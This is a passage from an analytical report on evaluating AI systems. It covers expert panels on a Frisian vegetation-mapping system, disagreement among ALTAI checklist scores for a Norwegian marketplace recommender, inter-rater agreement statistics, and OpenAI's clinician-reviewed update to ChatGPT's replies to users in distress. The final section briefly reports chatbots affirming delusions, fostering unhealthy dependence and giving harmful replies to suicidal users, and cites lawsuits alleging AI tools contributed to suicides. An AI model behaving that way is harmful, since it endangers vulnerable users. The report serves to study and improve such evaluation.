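Next, the panel writes socio-technical scenarios, which describe a system in use and the people around it. A template in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) covers who authorised the system, who uses it, whom its results affect directly or indirectly, and what each group hopes for and fears. Fryslân's ecologists and land managers would use the maps, while farmers and other business owners could be affected by them. If the map showed a lot of grass beside one farm, for example, people might suspect that farmer of emitting more nitrogen than others.

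The panel then collects claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement precise enough to check, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports it. One simple claim was that the system did not infringe privacy. The argument was that the images were too coarse to identify anyone, and the evidence was the technical experts' finding that one pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. A permit decision would rest on the harder claim that grass on the heath shows how much nitrogen a nearby farm emits. The panel found no adequate support for this claim, because grass also spreads for reasons other than nitrogen and the system cannot trace nitrogen to its source. The construct validity of grass cover is therefore doubtful as a measure of nitrogen pollution, and even more doubtful as a measure of one farmer's share.

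Three working groups (technical, ecological, and ethics and rights) then described the issues in their own words. The ecologists wrote that it was unclear how the maps would be used in decision-making, and that this raised concerns about fairness.

After that, each group translates its free text into the vocabulary of the EU guidelines, which contain four broad principles as well as the seven requirements. The ecologists placed the permit issue under four requirements:

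| Requirement | Part of it at issue | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Communication | Explicability |
| Accountability | Auditability | Fairness |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Participation of stakeholders | Fairness |
| Well-being of society and the environment | Social impact | Fairness |

The translation gives people from different fields a common language, but it does not provide criteria for evaluation, so an evaluator who reads "auditability" in the table still does not know what to check.

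The panel also identified tensions between values, which Vetter and colleagues sort into true dilemmas, which no option resolves; dilemmas in practice, which more data or better technology could ease; and false dilemmas, where a third option satisfies both values. In Fryslân the main tension was between the right to a healthy environment and farmers' freedom to run their farms. The panel left it to the government to balance the two, and suggested asking how much each new rule would restrict farmers and how much it would benefit the environment.

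Finally, the panel makes recommendations and plans later checks, which Vetter and colleagues call "ethical maintenance". On permits, it advised the province not to use the system for decisions about individuals while its current limitations remained. This advice is far closer to a checkable requirement than the table above, since an auditor could search permit files for any decision that relied on the maps. The panel also recommended monitoring the system's performance, with thresholds that would trigger action such as retraining.

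### The fundamental rights assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment examines which rights a system may affect, how seriously, and whether the system's purpose justifies the effect. The EU AI Act requires one before certain high-risk systems go into use. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) points out that the Act does not clarify who counts as affected by a system's use. In a case like Fryslân's, this could leave it unclear whether farmers count.

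The panel used a Dutch tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). Utrecht University developed it for the Interior Ministry in 2021, according to *FRAIA in action*, a study of 15 projects that used it (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024). Staff with technical, legal and ethical roles normally discuss its questions with a facilitator and record their answers (interview, Government of the Netherlands, 2024).

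The part on rights has seven steps. An organisation identifies the rights at stake, finds the relevant legislation and grades how serious the infringement is. It then states its objectives and asks whether the algorithm is suitable for them, whether it is necessary, and whether the objectives outweigh the infringement. To avoid duplicating Z-Inspection, the panel used only the first and third steps. It kept the first largely intact, but found the third step's four-level scale for seriousness too complex and instead suggested ways to reduce each risk.

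The panel did extend that first step by considering rights that the system might promote as well as rights it might infringe. It examined five:

| Right | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy living environment | Affected | Accurate maps could help protect the heath, and inaccurate ones could harm it |
| Personal autonomy | Not affected in the legal sense | Effects on farmers' work would not reach into their private lives |
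| Data protection | Not affected | The images are public and too coarse to identify people |
| Territorial privacy | Not affected | The system does not observe individuals or their homes |
| Good administration | Possibly affected | Officials might have to justify a decision using a map they cannot explain |

Because steps were left out, the question of necessity stayed open, even though the panel discussed the system's purpose at length. The panel's ecologists noted that running a non-AI method on the same satellite images would show more clearly what the AI contributed. Without that comparison, the province could not tell whether it needed deep learning or only satellite images.

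Grading seriousness is also difficult outside Fryslân. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, found that measuring risks to human rights was a particular concern. One interviewee also worried about "invading some other team's scope".

### What the panel found

The technical group rated the prototype at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that developers had tested it in realistic conditions but it was not ready for operational use. Experts had hand-picked training areas close to moorland, so the system might fail elsewhere. Some test areas lay near training areas, which could inflate its score. Ecologists had no way to report errors to the developers, and the company held almost all knowledge of the system.

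How much these weaknesses matter depends on the system's intended use, which was also unclear. The province might keep its slow cycle of full surveys and use the system to fill in the years between them, or ecologists might survey a small area more often and use the system to map the rest. The second plan requires a system that works in places that were not in its training data, and the panel had no evidence that this one did.

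The ecological group was more positive. It concluded that the system had mapped more accurately than people, at about 70–90% against 60–70%. (Interoperable Europe gives 80% and 65%.) This is the least secure of the panel's findings. The system's figure came from the company's technical report, while leaders of the field team had given the human figure verbally. The province's criterion also treated the ecologists' maps as correct. If the company scored its system in the same way, the system's figure measures how closely it agrees with those maps. That cannot show that the system is better than the ecologists, because it would be marked wrong wherever it was right and the map was wrong.

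The scoring was also lenient. The developers counted a match whenever the system and the ecologist both put grass cover above 50%, or both put it below. A square with no grass that the system graded as 20–40% would count as correct.

The technical group proposed a better test for the next survey. One ecologist would map the area without seeing the system's output, and a second would check the system's output against that map and the satellite images. This would also show how much ecologists differ from each other and give the province an independent human baseline, which Amsterdam lost in its live pilot.

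### How the experts handled disagreement

Z-Inspection delays group discussion so that members of the most vocal discipline do not set the agenda. Working groups write their first reports separately, exchange them for comment and then revise them. Members from each group merge the lists of issues and try to reach consensus. When two opposing views both have good arguments and published research behind them, Vetter and colleagues advise recording both. This proved useful in an assessment of a tool that helps dermatologists recognise malignant skin lesions, where an open disagreement between experts led the designers to refine the tool's main goal.

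Fryslân had a disagreement of this kind over missed grass. The system tended to overlook grass and seldom reported grass that was not there. The panel's ecologists considered this the better kind of error, because false alarms would send money and fieldwork to the wrong places. Local ecologists saw the underestimation as a problem, and the ethics and rights group warned that it could lead to too little protection and the loss of whole ecosystems. Boonstra and colleagues report all these views without deciding between them. The province's criterion, overall accuracy, does not settle the question because it treats both errors alike. Whereas Amsterdam had to decide which error to equalise, Fryslân would have to decide how much missed grass it could accept, and the panel did not set a limit.

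Consensus also hides how much the experts disagreed at first. In an assessment of a system that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts raised over 50 issues. Groups filed similar issues under very different EU requirements, and the team needed language-processing software to find the overlaps. Vetter and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, since each profession notices something different. But it also suggests low inter-rater reliability, at least in mapping issues to requirements, and they report no statistic, such as kappa, to measure it. A panel could measure it with little extra work by recording each member's first judgement before discussion. The assessors of a Norwegian marketplace's recommender did something close to this when they scored it independently.

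### What changed and what went badly

The province published a model card, defined the measures for judging results, and began reporting how well the system performs in places and years outside its training data. These changes answer several of the technical group's criticisms, though Boonstra and colleagues give no figures from the new tests. They also do not report whether local ecologists' trust in the system, which the panel had treated as a separate problem, improved. When they wrote, the province was still improving the system, and its policymakers were not using it, partly because of the panel's concerns and partly because it was an innovation project. Interoperable Europe still lists it as in development.

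The participants acknowledge that the work took a great deal of time and that the experts contributed unevenly because they were volunteers. Discussions were in English, which made it hard for some members to respond quickly on legal and ethical points. Scientists and policymakers used different jargon, and the technical group spent much of its early discussion working out what the claims about the system were.

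The panel depended on the province's willingness to supply information and act on the advice. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a system's owner may have reasons to withhold evidence or ignore the results. In some earlier assessments, important evidence arrived only near the end.

The order of work also caused problems. Experts who join late can unsettle a team, but a panel sometimes discovers only halfway through that it lacks a skill. With very early prototypes, developers may revise the design every time an assessor asks a question, so the panel ends up assessing an outdated version. Boonstra and colleagues therefore suggest limiting an assessment at the idea stage to one or two days of workshops. They would reserve the full process for complex, high-risk systems, which raises the question of whether a vegetation map needed it.

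### Two medical assessments

*What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020) gives an insider's account of an earlier panel, which assessed a device for detecting signs of heart disease in electrocardiograms. The manufacturer invited the panel but had no member on it. One online meeting broke down into an argument about capital punishment after Brusseau used an example from Kant. The panel also changed its set of ethical principles more than once, and had to rebuild its analysis each time.

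Handling the device was more productive. It displayed only red or green, and seeing the colours led the panel to ask whether a green light would encourage a patient to eat badly, or a red one would make them give up activities they could safely enjoy. These are questions of validation, and a written specification might not have prompted them.

The panel could not finish until each member filled in a short form, much like a checklist, describing every issue and assigning it to a principle and a requirement. The members quickly agreed once they compared forms, though Brusseau admits that some nuance was lost.

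Beuthan and colleagues assessed a more recent system in Seoul. It explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes by showing how much each gene or variant adds to the score. The panel judged it not ready for clinical use. Nobody had tested whether doctors could explain risk better with it, and its makers had not specified who should use it or for which decisions. The panel called for thresholds for accuracy and reliability but did not set any. The researchers now plan a study with users, which is the right way to test a claim about understanding.

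Unlike in Fryslân, two of the tool's developers belonged to the medical working group. This is reasonable in co-design, where assessors help improve a system at an early stage, but it makes the result less independent.

The Seoul team also piloted HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA has four steps: analysing risks in context, engaging stakeholders, assessing the impacts, and planning how to reduce them. The team had ChatGPT draft answers for the first step and then reviewed them. The drafts contained errors and generalities that needed substantial revision, and the review was awkward because no member could explain where a point had come from. But the drafts also included considerations that the panel had missed in its earlier discussions.

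### Does a panel find more than a checklist?

The network mainly argues that a fixed checklist cannot adapt to the case. Vetter and colleagues criticise ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, because it does not check whether the answers are true and because many of its questions did not fit their cases. It has a long set of questions about cyberattacks, for instance, though the devices they assessed were not connected to the internet. The criticism about unchecked answers is serious. Irrelevant questions waste time, but they do not show that a checklist misses anything important.

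The Fryslân review offers better evidence. When the ethics and rights group moved from the list of rights to open discussion, it added questions about whether ecologists would lose their skills, who would profit from the system, and why farmers and not car drivers should bear the burden. Boonstra and colleagues conclude that starting from rights "funnels and constrains" the discussion. But the same people used both approaches in turn, so the extra issues may have come from the broader framework, from more time, or from having already thought about the case. The panel had also left out most of FRAIA's steps on rights, so the review was not a fair test of the full tool.

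In the Seoul pilot, by contrast, a structured set of questions helped identify issues that open discussion had missed. The two cases suggest that the approaches reveal different issues, and that a panel would benefit from discussing freely first and then using a list of questions to fill gaps, so that the list doesn't set the agenda.

None of these accounts measures the difference between review by a panel and review with a checklist. A proper comparison would give the same system to several panels and several checklist teams, with equal hours and access to the same documents. Reviewers who did not know which team had found which issue would then judge whether each issue was real and important. Using several panels would also show whether different groups of experts find the same problems.

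Such a study would ideally come from outside the network. Vetter and colleagues include the developers of Z-Inspection, Brusseau sat on the heart-device panel, and the reports on Fryslân and Seoul were both written by participants. Even the European Commission's page relies on interviews with participants. Their involvement lets them describe the work's failures in detail, and several do so candidly, but it makes their judgement that the effort was worthwhile less reliable.

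## A Norwegian marketplace's recommender: four assessments with one checklist

The Fryslân panel published its members' joint conclusions, which do not show how much the members disagreed before they talked. A Norwegian study kept its assessors separate. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) report that they and the company behind an online marketplace each assessed the same product recommender with the same checklist. On one of the seven EU requirements, the scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top.

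### What the checklist covers

ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, has a section for each of the seven requirements, and most sections have several parts. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the transparency section has three:

- Traceability: can the organisation trace which data and which model led to a recommendation?
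- Explainability: did it explain the system's decisions to users, and does it survey whether they understand them?
- Communication: did it tell users about the system's purpose, limitations and error rates?

The section on technical robustness includes questions about simulated attacks and tested fallback plans. In the fairness section, an organisation has to say whether it considered more than one definition of fairness and whether it consulted the affected communities.

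Most of the questions are about what the organisation did, and few are about how the system behaves. A marketplace could truthfully answer that it has a procedure for monitoring bias while its recommender still shows well-paid jobs or expensive goods mainly to men. ALTAI also sets no thresholds. If Amsterdam had applied it to its welfare model, the checklist would have prompted the city to say whether it had a quantitative measure of fairness, but not how large a gap between groups was acceptable. In this report's terms, ALTAI helps an organisation think about requirements, but whoever fills it in has to set the criteria.

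The expert group intended the list for organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it, and recommended that a mixed team, including procurement officers and front-line staff, complete it. Good results on the list do not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements.

### How the online tool produces scores and advice

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains the web version's colour code. Answers to questions on a white background describe the system, answers to blue questions contribute to recommendations, and red text marks where the organisation rates its own compliance. At the end, the tool draws a radar chart with one axis per requirement and lists its recommendations.

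Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, give the rating scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-existing |
| 1 | Completely inadequate |
| 2 | Almost adequate |
| 3 | Adequate |
| 4 | Fully adequate |

On this account, the score is largely the assessor's own opinion, not a result the tool calculates from factual answers. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, note that users also cannot see how much each question contributes to the final scores. Other instruments have the same problem. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three impact assessment forms, many students did not understand how the forms produced their numeric scores.

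The ratings and the advice depend on different answers, so a requirement can be rated poorly and still draw few recommendations. Rajamäki and colleagues used ALTAI on three pilots of AI for older people's healthcare. Technical robustness had the worst result overall but drew only five recommendations, all for one pilot, while fairness drew 43. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team's two lower-scoring requirements produced no recommendations. A manager who reads a short list of advice as a sign of good performance could therefore be misled.

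### How the four assessments took place

The Norwegian company runs a platform where people buy and sell used goods. It uses AI in several places, so the researchers mapped a buyer's path from search to delivery and narrowed the assessment to the recommender. The recommender, which the company had bought ready-made, suggests products based on a user's interests, browsing, earlier purchases and demographics.

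The three researchers, from the institute SINTEF, had expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They read through ALTAI together and then tried it out on one requirement, human agency and oversight. Each completed that section alone, noting ambiguous questions and missing information. They discussed these notes to interpret the questions more consistently, and then each assessed the recommender on all seven requirements. A senior manager and a senior technical employee completed the company's assessment together.

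Calibrating on one section is a sensible precaution, but agreeing on what "over-reliance" means does not settle what counts as an adequate explanation or a fair recommendation. Tokas and colleagues also describe the calibration only for the researchers, so the company's staff may have read the questions differently from the start.

### The scores

Tokas and colleagues describe the results from a radar chart, so the figures below are approximate.

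| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1–1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middle | 3 | 3.5–4 | 1–1.5 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Low to middle | 1.5 | Low | 1–1.5 |

One assessor rated the recommender's transparency "non-existent", two rated it "adequate" and the company rated it "fully adequate". The scores were closest on technical robustness, which most assessors rated fairly low.

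Self-interest may have influenced individual answers in the company's self-assessment, but it does not explain the whole pattern. The company gave itself about 4 for transparency and for privacy, but only 1 to 1.5 on the other five requirements, mostly lower than Analyst 2's scores.

When Tokas and colleagues asked the company how useful the analysis had been for evaluating the recommender's quality and functionality, it answered "very little useful", because the questions seemed meant for firms that develop their own algorithms. The company also called the method very thorough. The researchers see this as a strength, though a thorough questionnaire is not necessarily useful, and they report only two of the nine follow-up answers. They found the advice relevant but generic. For example, one standard recommendation is to provide a "stop button" for aborting an operation, which makes sense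 for an autonomous machine but is hard to apply to an online shop.

### Assessing a component that someone else built

The researchers had no full description of the recommender's architecture, no documentation of its training data, and no results from tests of performance, bias or security. The company could not supply all of this information. Its technical lead said it had "bought standard off-the-shelf products", and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how the component worked.

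Tokas and colleagues did not ask the supplier for its documents, because they wanted to test ALTAI under the conditions buyers usually face. That choice makes the study realistic, but it also leaves the study without an assessment by a fully informed person to compare with the four it has.

The gap matters most for fairness. Recommenders can favour items that are already popular, reinforce their own earlier suggestions, or treat people differently because of demographic data. The assessors had no access to the model or its test results, so they could consider only its observable behaviour and the company's controls around it. ALTAI does little to help a buyer with this, because many of its questions assume a developer's knowledge.

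A buyer could still create test accounts that differ only in age or gender and compare what the recommender shows them, which requires no access to the model. It could also require the supplier's test results in the contract. Neither step would answer every question in ALTAI, but each would give assessors evidence to examine together.

Assessors who know a system fully can pose a different problem if they are judging their own work. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports the developers' own ALTAI assessment of a system that estimates age from dental X-rays. The lowest score was 3.66, for human agency and oversight, and the developers responded by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. An outside assessor might have asked for more. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that people are not normally allowed to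 audit their own work.

### Four causes that the study cannot separate

Tokas and colleagues give several reasons for the spread in scores. Documentation was missing, and they found the questions broad and abstract. (According to the website for the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group had revised the list after a pilot to make the questions understandable and limit adjectives open to interpretation.) The tool also has no "don't know" option, so assessors had to guess, and their guesses look the same as informed answers in the chart. The assessors may also have held different values.

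Tokas and colleagues argue that better documentation can reduce disagreements that come from missing information, but that assessors can only make disagreements that come from values explicit and record them. For example, a test report can settle whether the supplier tested the recommender against attacks. But two people who disagree about whether a marketplace should use demographic data to sell more goods may still disagree after reading every document. Tokas and colleagues expect values to matter most for fairness and societal well-being, and least for technical robustness, where questions in principle have factual answers.

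A zero for transparency could have several causes, and the chart would look the same for each. The assessor might have found no documentation and guessed that none existed. The assessor might have taken the question to be about tracing the model's reasoning, while a colleague took it to be about informing users. Or the assessor might have known exactly what the company told users and thought it far too little.

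The assessors differed from one another in expertise, assumptions and possibly values all at once, and the company also knew more about its own service, so the study's design cannot separate the effects of these differences on the assessments. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The pattern of scores also leaves open whether missing information was the main cause of the disagreement. The scores were closest on technical robustness, where the assessors lacked all the relevant test results and one might therefore expect the widest spread. But assessors who see no evidence of testing may all give a low mark, and would then agree because they lacked the same information.

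A follow-up study could separate the causes of disagreement by having assessors score the system three times. They would first score it with a "don't know" option and give a written reason for each answer. They would then receive the supplier's documents and score it again. Finally, they would agree on what each question meant and score it a third time. Changes in the second round would point to missing information, and changes in the third to unclear wording. Much of the remaining disagreement would probably come from values. A second group should rescore without new material, since people may change their answers just because they have had time to think.

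Other research supports two of the proposed causes. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 practitioners use an online questionnaire to classify their own systems under the EU AI Act, then collected data from 67 more. People struggled with terms such as "safety component". When asked about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which often led to a wrong classification. Values can matter too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed systematically because they held different views of what AI should do.

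### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, the measure that corrected the two lawyers' agreement for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The lawyers passed letters at the same rate, but assessors often differ in strictness, and chance agreement then depends on both rates. In this invented example, two assessors judge whether each of 50 recommenders is adequately transparent:

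| | Second assessor: adequate | Second assessor: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: adequate | 20 | 10 |
| First assessor: inadequate | 5 | 15 |

The two assessors agree on 20 + 15 = 35 of the 50 systems, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first assessor calls 60% of the systems adequate and the second calls 50% adequate. By chance, both would say "adequate" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the systems and "inadequate" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

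This version of kappa is too crude for a scale such as ALTAI's, because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as seriously as one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. A gap of four levels counts four times as much as a gap of one level with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors gave 30 ratings of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic ones, so a reader needs to know which weights a study used.

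Kappa also depends on how much the rated items differ. Coders in *Reflective Computing* (2026) scored computing systems on seven dimensions and agreed exactly 92% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.56. Nearly every system belonged at the same level, so most of the agreement counted as chance in the formula.

### Why one system is not enough

The Norwegian study is the extreme case of this dependence because it has only one system. Suppose two assessors rate one recommender on one requirement. If they agree, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and the kappa formula becomes zero divided by zero. If they disagree, both are 0, and kappa is 0 no matter how far apart the ratings are. Neither result measures the assessors' reliability. Adding assessors would give a better picture of opinion about this recommender, but would not show whether ALTAI can distinguish more trustworthy systems from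 less trustworthy ones.

If the transparency scores are taken as 0, 3, 3 and 4, the six possible pairs of assessments differ by an average of 2 levels, more than the 1.6 expected if assessors picked levels from 0 to 4 at random. This comparison somewhat understates how consistent ALTAI assessments are, because transparency had the widest spread of the seven requirements. It shows that one assessor's transparency score for this recommender deserves little trust, but not how closely assessors would agree on other systems.

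The seven requirements are a poor basis for a single agreement coefficient, because they concern different things and seven is a very small number of items. Pooling can also make agreement look better than it is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters, to measure how much people agreed when rating a system's answers on several dimensions. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for three other dimensions. The pooled kappa was 0.54, above the average of the separate ones, because differences between the dimensions also counted towards it.

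A useful reliability study needs several assessors and many systems. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of annotators independently rated reporting on the social impacts of AI models. Their agreement was fairly high. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for different pairs of raters, was 0.75 on a sample of 140 ratings and 0.83 on another of 250. Rating what a report contains is probably easier than judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so these results do not show that ALTAI assessments would agree as closely.

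Anyone running such a study would also have to decide which kind of agreement matters. Reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) agreed strongly on how to rank three systems but much less on their scores, because some reviewers were consistently harsher than others. Agreement on the ranking would be enough for a buyer choosing between three recommenders, but a company that wants to know whether its own system is "adequate" needs reviewers to agree on the scores.

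Published evidence of this kind is scarce for ALTAI. Teams tend to produce one joint assessment. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), for example, researchers and industry specialists refined a single assessment of a driver-assistance system in stages. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, 78 practitioners each classified their own system. Rajamäki and colleagues report that project partners considered ALTAI reliable, but one person represented each pilot, so the partners cannot have meant inter-rater reliability.

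High agreement would not be enough either. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted requirements of the EU AI Act into categories, and kappas ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 depending on the pair of raters and the category. According to the paper, agreement among people from the same profession shows consistency but does not prove that their interpretation is right.

### Is disagreement useful?

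Tokas and colleagues treat the poor agreement as information. They regard the charts as aids to discussion that show where assessors disagree or lack evidence, and they found the process valuable even though the scores varied too much. Security assessment provides some support for this view. The two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* disagreed mostly where documents described a control but nothing in the software showed that anyone enforced it, so their disagreements pointed fairly directly to the missing evidence.

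That worked because the assessors had to tie each rating to specific evidence. ALTAI's chart doesn't give reasons for the ratings, so the company can see from the gap between 0 and 4 on transparency that something needs discussing, but not whether to request documents, clarify a question or debate a value. Agreement can also hide missing evidence. A company that discussed only the requirements on which ratings differed most would skip technical robustness, although nobody outside the supplier had seen any security test results.

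The expert group recommends that a team complete the list together, but disagreement becomes visible only if several people complete it separately. An organisation that follows this advice gets only one chart. In the Norwegian case, it could have been Analyst 1's or the company's, and a reader of either chart could not have known how different the other was.

The reply is therefore a reasonable defence of ALTAI as an aid to discussion, provided that assessors first work alone and write down their reasons. Even then, the evidence that it is useful comes mainly from the researchers who ran the exercise, and no group discussed the recommender without ALTAI for comparison. The reply fails to defend ALTAI as a measure, because a result that depends this heavily on who applies the checklist cannot show whether a system meets a requirement. Radclyffe and colleagues had praised ALTAI as "an objective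 tool that can measure the results". The Norwegian scores are evidence against that, at least for a bought-in component with little documentation. Tokas and colleagues make no claim about how ALTAI would perform with full documentation, and they advise against using it to derive a definitive score.

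## ChatGPT and users in distress: clinicians as reviewers

The Norwegian assessors rated only one recommender, so their scores could not show how reliably they judge such systems. Experts who review a chatbot can rate hundreds of separate replies, so their agreement can be measured. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes such a review. More than 170 clinicians helped the company change how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI released the update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025.

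*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. It also cites several lawsuits alleging that AI tools caused or contributed to suicides.

### From a duty of care to descriptions of replies

OpenAI began with principles in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and made several of them more explicit for this update. The model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may reflect distress, respond with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

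A principle such as respecting relationships does not tell a reviewer whether a particular reply is acceptable. OpenAI therefore wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. In outline:

| Area | Signs in the conversation | Desired reply | Undesired reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Signs of either, or milder signals such as an isolated delusion | Responds to the distress and guides the user towards care | Affirms the ungrounded belief |
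| Self-harm and suicide | Suicidal thoughts, or several weaker signs that add up | Directs the user to a crisis line or other professional help | Gives instructions for self-harm |
| Emotional reliance | Attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | Encourages contact with other people | Encourages unhealthy dependence |

One of OpenAI's examples concerns a user who believes passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the desired reply, ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

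The guides are one part of a five-step process. OpenAI maps the possible harms, starts measuring them, reviews its definitions with outside experts, retrains the model or changes the product, and then measures again. The clinicians' review of the definitions is a form of validation, and their later rating of replies is closer to verification.

The company uses the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. If a guide recommended crisis lines too readily, for example, the model would learn to do the same and its score would rise. Amsterdam had a similar problem with its "investigation worthy" label, because an error in the definition would affect both the system and its test. The company also measures undesired replies but published no threshold for how many it would accept.

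### What the clinicians wrote and rated

The 170 clinicians who took part were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many of them rated replies.

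Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of replies to 24%, or from 5% to 2.4%, which would leave a user in crisis facing very different risks.

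The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa is. If clinicians judged half of all replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies judged undesirable, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer.

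### Three results with different baselines

For each area, OpenAI reported clinicians' ratings of replies to challenging conversations, an automated grader's scores for replies on a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations, and its own estimate of the change in real traffic.

| Area | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated grader: compliant replies, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Real traffic: fewer non-compliant replies than August GPT-5 |
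|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% (677 rated) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 rated) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 rated) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

OpenAI's headline figure, a reduction of 65% to 80%, is the estimate from real traffic. The clinicians' results do not confirm it, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two results compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' figure therefore includes any improvement made between GPT-4o and the August version. To check the update itself, clinicians would have had to rate replies from the August and October versions side by side.

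OpenAI chose the hard conversations because they were likely to produce undesired replies, so the scores on them don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also wanted them hard enough that models would not soon reach perfect scores. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The older model's 27% is therefore low partly because of how the conversations were selected, and an equally good model that failed on different conversations would probably have scored higher.

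It is also less clear than it seems what the automated grader measured. In its main report, OpenAI describes the scores as compliance with desired behaviour, but the addendum gives nearly identical figures under the name "not_unsafe", a check that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. These are different measures, because a cold reply consisting only of a phone number might contain nothing disallowed and still be a poor answer to someone in distress.

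### Monitoring conversations that are rare

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users, and heightened emotional attachment at 0.15%. These events are so rare that a small error in detection has a large effect on the estimates.

Suppose that 0.15% of conversations (OpenAI's figure refers to users) contain signs of suicidal planning. An invented detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For a million conversations, the results would be:

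| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Signs absent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged conversations contain the signs, so the detector's precision is about 12%, while its recall is 90%. Precision is low because ordinary conversations are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber the real cases. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 57%. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

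An analyst who took every flag at face value would estimate that 1.13% of conversations contain the signs, more than seven times the true share. Someone who knew both error rates could correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

This gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.15%. But if the analyst believed the false-flag rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, that error of a tenth of a percentage point would nearly double the estimate, to 0.26%.

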